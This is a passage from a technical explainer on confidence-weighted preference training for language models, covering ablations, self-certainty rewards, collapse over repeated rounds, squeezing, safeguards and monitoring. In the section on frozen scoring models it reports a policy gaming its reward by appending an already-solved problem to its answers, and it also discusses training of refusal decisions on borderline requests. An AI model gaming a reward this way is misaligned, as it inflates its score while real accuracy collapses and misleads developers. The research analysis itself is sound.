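An ablation compares the two views of confidence. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on three tests when the weight rises with confidence and when it falls. Plain GRPO scored 30.44%.

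| Confidence factor | Favouring hard questions | Favouring easy questions | Favouring medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| c̄ (confident responses count more) | 31.14% | 31.74% | 31.98% |
| 1 − c̄ (unsure responses count more) | 30.15% | 30.34% | 31.16% |

Favouring confidence did better in all three columns. But the paper reports a different score elsewhere, 31.53%, for the best setting here, so differences of half a point may be noise. In those other results, difficulty alone scored 31.32%, and adding confidence gained only 0.21 points. The 1 − c̄ factor also starts out much smaller than c̄, so the two rows may differ in update size as well as in which examples they emphasise.

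Favouring hard questions did worse than favouring easy ones, the opposite of what the Plug-and-Play framework would suggest. The training data may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues supply a correct solution when the model has none, so even a problem the model never solves gives a usable pair. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, the model has nothing to imitate on such a problem.

### Four kinds of answer

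Suppose a model attempts a question with two possible answers 16 times. It gives one answer 15 times and the other once, and its confidence in each answer matches these shares, 0.94 and 0.06. The table shows how several methods treat each answer, assuming a program has checked it. The confidence column gives the answer's contribution to the product weight, and the CoDaPO column gives the difficulty factor before it is multiplied by c̄.

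| Answer | Likely meaning | Confidence weighting | ConfPO | Plug-and-Play | CoDaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | The model has mostly learned this | 0.94 | Usually skips the answer token | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Right, low confidence | A gap in knowledge, or a lucky guess | 0.06 | Trains on the answer token | 1.94 | 0.23 |
| Wrong, high confidence | A mistake the model repeats | 0.94 | Usually skips the answer token | 1.94 | 0.23 |
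| Wrong, low confidence | A slip | 0.06 | Trains on the answer token | 1.00 | 0.23 |

A preference pair combines two of these rows. If the model usually fails the question, the chosen answer is right with low confidence and the rejected one is wrong with high confidence. If it usually succeeds, the pair combines the other two rows. The product weight is 0.06 both times, so it can't distinguish a persistent mistake from an occasional slip. Plug-and-Play gives the persistent mistake nearly twice the weight, and Omni-DPO's performance factor would also favour it. (Saturation can erase even the differences between the rows.)

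A low probability also doesn't show whether the model hasn't learned the right answer or drew an unlikely token by chance. To find out, a developer has to look at the probabilities of the other answers. In the earlier example, "24" was an accident because the right answer had a probability of 0.95. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers, it hasn't learned which one is right. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95 and the right one has 0.05, the model is confident in the wrong answer, and the right answer is the one it most needs to learn.

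Even then, the argument for a large update applies only to the answer, and the one about chance draws only to the trace. Weighting only the trace by confidence would be consistent with both arguments, but none of the methods in this section does this.

All of this depends on the label. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated, it gives an answer a probability of 0.05, and a judge marks that answer right. If the judge errs 10% of the time, independently of the model, the chance that the answer really is right is

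(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

When the model has low confidence in an answer and the label comes from an unreliable source, the label is more likely wrong than right, so it makes sense to reduce its weight. If a program with an error rate of 0.1% marks the answer, the label has a 98% chance of being right, and the same low confidence indicates a gap in what the model knows. Low confidence should therefore reduce the weight of doubtful labels much more than that of verified ones.

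When labels are unverified, a developer may not know in advance how the weight should depend on the model's scores. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a small neural network that learns to set the weight from the difference and the sum of the two responses' DPO scores.

### Decisions on which the model wavers

Some final answers are decisions, such as whether to refuse a borderline request or whether an agent should ask permission before sending an email. Confidence weighting could leave these decisions largely untrained. This is an inference from how the weight works, not an experimental result.

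Suppose 10% of a dataset's pairs concern borderline requests, where the model's confidence is 0.5 in both the chosen and the rejected decision. In the other 90%, it is 0.98 in both. Multiplying the two confidences gives weights of 0.25 and 0.96, so the borderline pairs' share of the first update falls from 10% to about 3%.

Training can also change these decisions most easily. Raising the log-odds of refusal by 1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 where the model already refuses reliably. A developer who used confidence weighting while trying to move the boundary between refusing and helping would discount the examples closest to it.

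The noise argument still partly applies here, because people disagree about borderline requests and their labels are less reliable than an answer key. But the model's uncertainty doesn't show whether the label is unreliable or the model hasn't learned the developer's policy. The developer could have several people label each borderline pair independently and, where they agree, set the weight to 1 regardless of the model's confidence. In this example, that would restore the borderline share to about 10%.

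An average safety score could hide the problem if most of the test prompts are clear-cut. To detect it, a developer would need to train models with and without the weighting and compare them on borderline prompts alone, counting both the harmful requests each model accepts and the harmless ones it refuses.

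## How can confidence weighting go wrong over repeated training?

Testing a model after one round of training can miss problems that build up over several. Many developers repeat the whole process, as Pang and colleagues did, so after the first round the confidences come from a model that earlier weighting has already changed. Where training made the model surer of its answers, similar pairs get more weight in the next round, which makes it surer still. Detaching the weight doesn't stop this feedback loop, because developers recompute w from the changed policy in the next round.

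The strength of the feedback loop depends on how the weight is calculated. Suppose both answers in a pair start with a confidence of 0.60, and training moves the chosen one to 0.80 and the rejected one to 0.30. A weight based on the chosen answer alone rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so the pair gains influence as the model learns it. A weight based on the product of the two confidences falls from 0.36 to 0.24. With the product, the loop comes mainly from new pairs, because a sharper policy generates more high-confidence answers, which take a growing share of the training signal.

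### Rare right answers fall behind

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.05 in a right answer and 0.90 in a wrong one. The pair's weight is the product of the two, 0.045, so with plain gradient descent the pair moves the model about 22 times more slowly than in unweighted DPO. A minimum weight of 0.1 reduces that to 10 times.

Confidence weighting can delay learning of a rare correct answer longer if the weight is computed once than if it is updated during training. If we ignore DPO's factor σ(−m), the logit of a one-token correct answer weighted by its own confidence c rises in proportion to c(1 − c) instead of 1 − c. When c is recomputed at every step, going from 0.05 to 0.50 takes 6.4 times as long as it would without a weight, because the weight grows as the answer becomes more likely. When the weight stays fixed at 0.05, the same increase takes 20 times as long as it would without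 a weight.

Sampling adds to the delay because a preference pair needs a correct answer. If training on other problems lowers the model's success rate on a given problem from 5% to 2%, the chance that none of 16 outputs is correct rises from 44% to 72%.

Valid methods can disappear in a similar way. If the model solves a problem by two methods, and its confidence in the final answer is 0.98 with the first and 0.80 with the second, the first gets about 22% more weight in every round of training. The second method could disappear while accuracy on single answers stays the same.

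### When confidence is the reward

Most of the evidence on repeated training comes from reinforcement learning without an answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty as the only reward. Its method, Intuitor, runs standard GRPO with this reward, so it reinforces outputs with above-average self-certainty.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the MATH problems. The untrained model scored 67.3% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH-500.

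| Reward | GSM8K: step 10, final | MATH-500: step 10, final |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 75.8%, 82.6% | 59.6%, 63.6% |
| Self-certainty | 81.1%, 79.2% | 61.8%, 61.2% |

Intuitor, which trains without correct answers, also raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on checked answers lowered it to 8.5%. But on mathematics, Intuitor's whole gain came in the first ten steps, and accuracy then fell slightly, while training on checked answers kept producing gains.

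In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on self-certainty and two related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then declined, eventually falling below that of the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the early gain came from learning to put answers in the required box. By step 20, the number of correct answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, while the number in any format had gone from 291 to 289. By step 40, the number in any format had fallen to 235.

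Words such as "but" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in a trace, became less frequent over the same period. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence, with shallow reasoning and early conclusions. Instruction-tuned models started out more confident and gained little. A Qwen model with extensive mathematical training was an exception and kept improving.

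A theorem by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describes the loop for a related reward. The model samples answers to a problem, and training rewards every output that matches the most common one. Let p be the probability of that answer. If a round of training ran all the way to its optimum, p would become

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous policy. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 60% would reach 97% after three such rounds. Real updates move only part of the way, so the climb takes longer. As long as the majority answer stays the same and p keeps rising, the model ends up giving its initial favourite every time, whether right or wrong.

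Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fit this account. Training on majority answers at first matched training on the true ones. The majority reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The form of the failure depended on the reward:

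- The probability of the whole output favoured brevity, so responses shrank.
- Entropy-based rewards led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. In a follow-up, training on problems where the rewarded output was mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. These were the same two it had corrected in the first experiment, so they were favourable test cases.

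### Two attempts to prevent the collapse

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, reproduced Intuitor's decline and found a more severe one on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, where self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. They then sorted the tokens of each output by certainty and rewarded one band at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth led to fast early gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains.

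The proposed remedy, SIF, compares outputs at several points of this ranking instead of by a single average. One output beats another if it has higher certainty at enough of those points, and SIF rewards an output only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible outputs. SIF excludes outputs that are too short to compare.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | Checked answers, best checkpoint |
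|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

These are averages over 12 tests of mathematics and science. The comparison puts SIF at a disadvantage because it uses SIF's last checkpoint but each rival's best one. Still, it is odd that a method trained without answers beats one trained with them on both Qwen models. Formatting may again be part of the explanation, since the untrained Qwen2.5-Math scored only 33.0% on GSM8K and every training method raised it above 75%.

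Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, anchor self-certainty to a small set of verified traces. Their method, HyTuning, measures how much each step of a trace raises the model's confidence in its eventual answer. It adds up the increases in log-probability, ignores the decreases, and divides by the number of steps. If G is the result, the weight is

w = α (1 − exp(−τG))

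with α, at most 1, as a cap and τ as a constant. For a problem with a verified trace, the self-certainty objective gets weight w and imitation of the verified trace gets 1 − w. Where confidence doesn't build up, the model therefore learns more from the verified solution. A plain confidence weight would just learn less from the example.

However, growing confidence is a weak sign of sound reasoning. In the earlier train-journey problem, both traces end with a confidence of 0.99, but G is 0.23 for the right trace and 0.84 for the wrong one, because the wrong answer started out less likely and its confidence rose more. Ma and colleagues found the same limit when experts judged real traces, which is why their weight levels off. Poorly supported conclusions clustered at low values of G, but high values didn't indicate better reasoning.

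Trained with few verified traces, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.1% across three specialist tests and one general knowledge test, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 47.8% for imitation alone. With full supervision it reached 56.7%, slightly below the 57.0% from GRPO with checked answers. The anchor seems to help most when labels are scarce.

### What carries over to checked answers

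All these methods use confidence to decide which outputs count as good. When a program checks the answers, confidence only determines how much each verdict counts, so a wrong answer is still rejected, however confident the model is in it. The more confident the model is in a wrong answer, the more strongly training pushes against it. The runaway growth of wrong majorities therefore doesn't occur here, except where the checker is wrong.

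The symmetry of the product weight gives it another protection. Suppose a writing habit raises answer confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 without improving the answer, and appears in half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones. With the product weight, outputs with the habit make up 58% of the weight on both the chosen and rejected sides, so the two effects cancel at the start of training. With a weight based on the chosen answer alone, they make up 58% of the chosen side but only 50% of the rejected side, so training would teach the habit round after round.

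When the model labels its own data, all the earlier evidence applies, and weighting could make matters worse by giving the most influence to the model's consistent errors.

Three problems remain even with a perfect checker: rare correct answers fall behind common ones, solution methods disappear, and the weights become uninformative. Ordinary training on checked answers also raises confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty rose after both GRPO and Intuitor. Each round of training can therefore worsen saturation and bring the weights closer together.

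The paper's one test of averaging the training signals from checked answers and self-certainty, in equal parts, showed no sign of a benefit. Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 83.6% and 63.6% for checked answers alone. The main results put the checked-answer run at 82.6% on GSM8K, so a difference of one point means little. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with checked answers scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with checked answers. This fits the other evidence that confidence is most useful as a signal early in training.

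### The squeezing effect

Plain DPO can also concentrate probability on responses the model already makes likely. *MaPPO* (2025) describes this "squeezing effect", a term from Ren and Sutherland, as reducing the probability of every response except the most confident one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that even the chosen response can lose probability, which Pang's team also observed.

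The cause is how a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose that after a rejected trace, four answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last answer is the rejected one. A gradient step against its log-probability lowers its logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability, so the most likely answer's logit rises most. After a step of size 1, the four probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected answer's probability fell by less than 0.01, so most of the top answer's 0.10 gain came from the two answers in between. If the rejected answer had started at 0.90, the same step would have lowered its probability slightly and raised those of all three others.

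If both answers followed the same text, the upward push on the chosen answer would exactly cancel these side effects. In reasoning pairs, the two answers usually follow different traces, so nothing cancels them.

The product weight should weaken squeezing for the answer tokens. Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is very improbable, and in that case c⁻ is close to zero, so the weight is too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes a similar approach, weakening the push on rejected responses only once they are very improbable, since more probable ones still carry information. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces squeezing to rejected outputs that are too easy.

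DPO's own factor, σ(−m), offers little protection here. When a rejected answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.01, with β = 0.1, the margin m grows by 0.45 and the factor drops only from 0.50 to 0.39. A recomputed product weight becomes 90 times smaller. That protection is lost if the weight is stored before training, and weighting by the chosen answer alone never provides it.

Some of WPO's gain may also have come from less squeezing, which may help explain why the rejected output's probability was the part of its weight that mattered. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why DPO tends to work better on the policy's own outputs, where the rejected responses are less improbable.

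A confidence weight probably reduces squeezing among answers but does little to reduce it among traces. A rejected trace can contain hundreds of improbable tokens and still end in an answer with a confidence of 0.99, and the pair then gets nearly full weight. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument about squeezing to whole sequences in reinforcement learning, where pushing down improbable outputs also sharpens the distribution. Nobody appears to have measured how confidence weighting affects squeezing among either answers or traces.

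### Which safeguards help?

The simplest safeguard is a minimum weight. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits weights to between 0.1 and 1.0 so that doubtful examples still contribute. In its system, COSE, one model writes questions, validates them, answers them and judges the answers. Each answer's weight is the question's quality score times the model's confidence as validator and as judge.

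COSE provides little evidence about how well a floor works. To compute confidence, it divides the entropy of the next-token distribution by the largest possible entropy and subtracts the result from one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even split between two tokens still gives a confidence of 0.94. The two confidences can hardly bring a weight down to the floor of 0.1, so the floor matters only for questions with a very low quality score, and the validator removes most of those. The reported results are also hard to believe. A 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 44% to 95% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without any human-written training data. These scores shouldn't count as evidence until someone reproduces them.

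Mixing in an unweighted loss has a similar effect to a floor but keeps the order of the low weights. With 20% of the loss unweighted, a pair's weight becomes 0.2 + 0.8w. The pair with confidences of 0.05 and 0.90 then gets 0.236, so the model learns from it about 4 times more slowly than in plain DPO, instead of 22 times. But the noisy pairs that the scheme was meant to down-weight also gain influence. A cap has no effect on a product of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. It becomes useful after a developer divides the weights by the batch average, because one high-confidence pair among many low-confidence ones could then dominate.

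Taking the confidence weights from a frozen model breaks the loop, since training can't change that model, but the policy can still learn to exploit it. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen model to score outputs in Intuitor, the policy learned around the 100th update to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed, while the version that scored outputs with the current policy stayed stable.

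That result shouldn't rule out frozen weights for preference pairs. Intuitor's policy gained directly from a higher score, whereas a symmetric weight on checked pairs doesn't reward confidence itself. The more likely problem is that the frozen model becomes outdated. It keeps assigning low confidence to an answer long after the policy has learned it, and the weight no longer falls when a rejected answer becomes improbable under the policy. Refreshing the frozen copy once per round would be a reasonable compromise.

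A penalty for drifting from the original model also limits the damage. Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench without the penalty and 15.3% with the default setting, although its mathematics scores hardly changed. DPO restrains drift through β and the reference model. But if the developer replaces the reference model with the latest policy every round, small drifts can add up.

Recalibration targets overconfidence directly. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence p after its answer, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 dropped from 89% to 4%.

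The model achieved this while varying its stated confidence. Its average squared error was 0.166, compared with 0.230 if it had always stated 35.8%. So stated confidence can recover some of the spread that answer probability loses. But it is a different signal from c, so a developer would have to test it as a weight and recheck its calibration after each round.

External checks matter more than any of these. He and colleagues found that rewards based on verifying a solution, where verifying is easier than solving, kept improving the model without the collapse they saw with internal rewards. For confidence weighting, this means a program or a reliable judge should decide which output is preferred, and the developer should verify confident answers too, since errors in them get the most weight.

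### What to monitor

The training loss and the margin can both look healthy during a failure. *Gradient-Gated DPO* warns against relying on the margin alone, since squeezing can occur without showing up in it. Average entropy is also a coarse measure. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that averaging over the whole vocabulary hides shifts among the most likely candidates, so it tracks their probabilities directly.

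| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence and accuracy on held-out problems | Confidence rises while accuracy stalls | Overconfidence |
| Share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9 | It grows from round to round | Reinforced errors |
| Effective sample size of the weights | It approaches the number of pairs | The weight no longer distinguishes between pairs |
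| Accuracy on problems the model rarely solved at the start | It stays flat while the average rises | Rare right answers left behind |
| Problems with at least one right answer in 16 samples, and the number of distinct methods | Either one falls | Loss of variety |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected outputs, separately | Both fall while the margin grows | Squeezing |
| Agreement between stored and recomputed weights | It weakens during a round | Stale weights |
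| Response length, repetition and words such as "wait" | A sudden change | Shallow reasoning, or a habit that inflates confidence |

Some of these signs will appear without any weighting, because ordinary training also makes models more confident and less varied. A developer should log the same quantities for an unweighted run on the same prompts. If rare correct answers don't become more common in either run, the cause is probably sampling, and a floor on the weights won't fix it.
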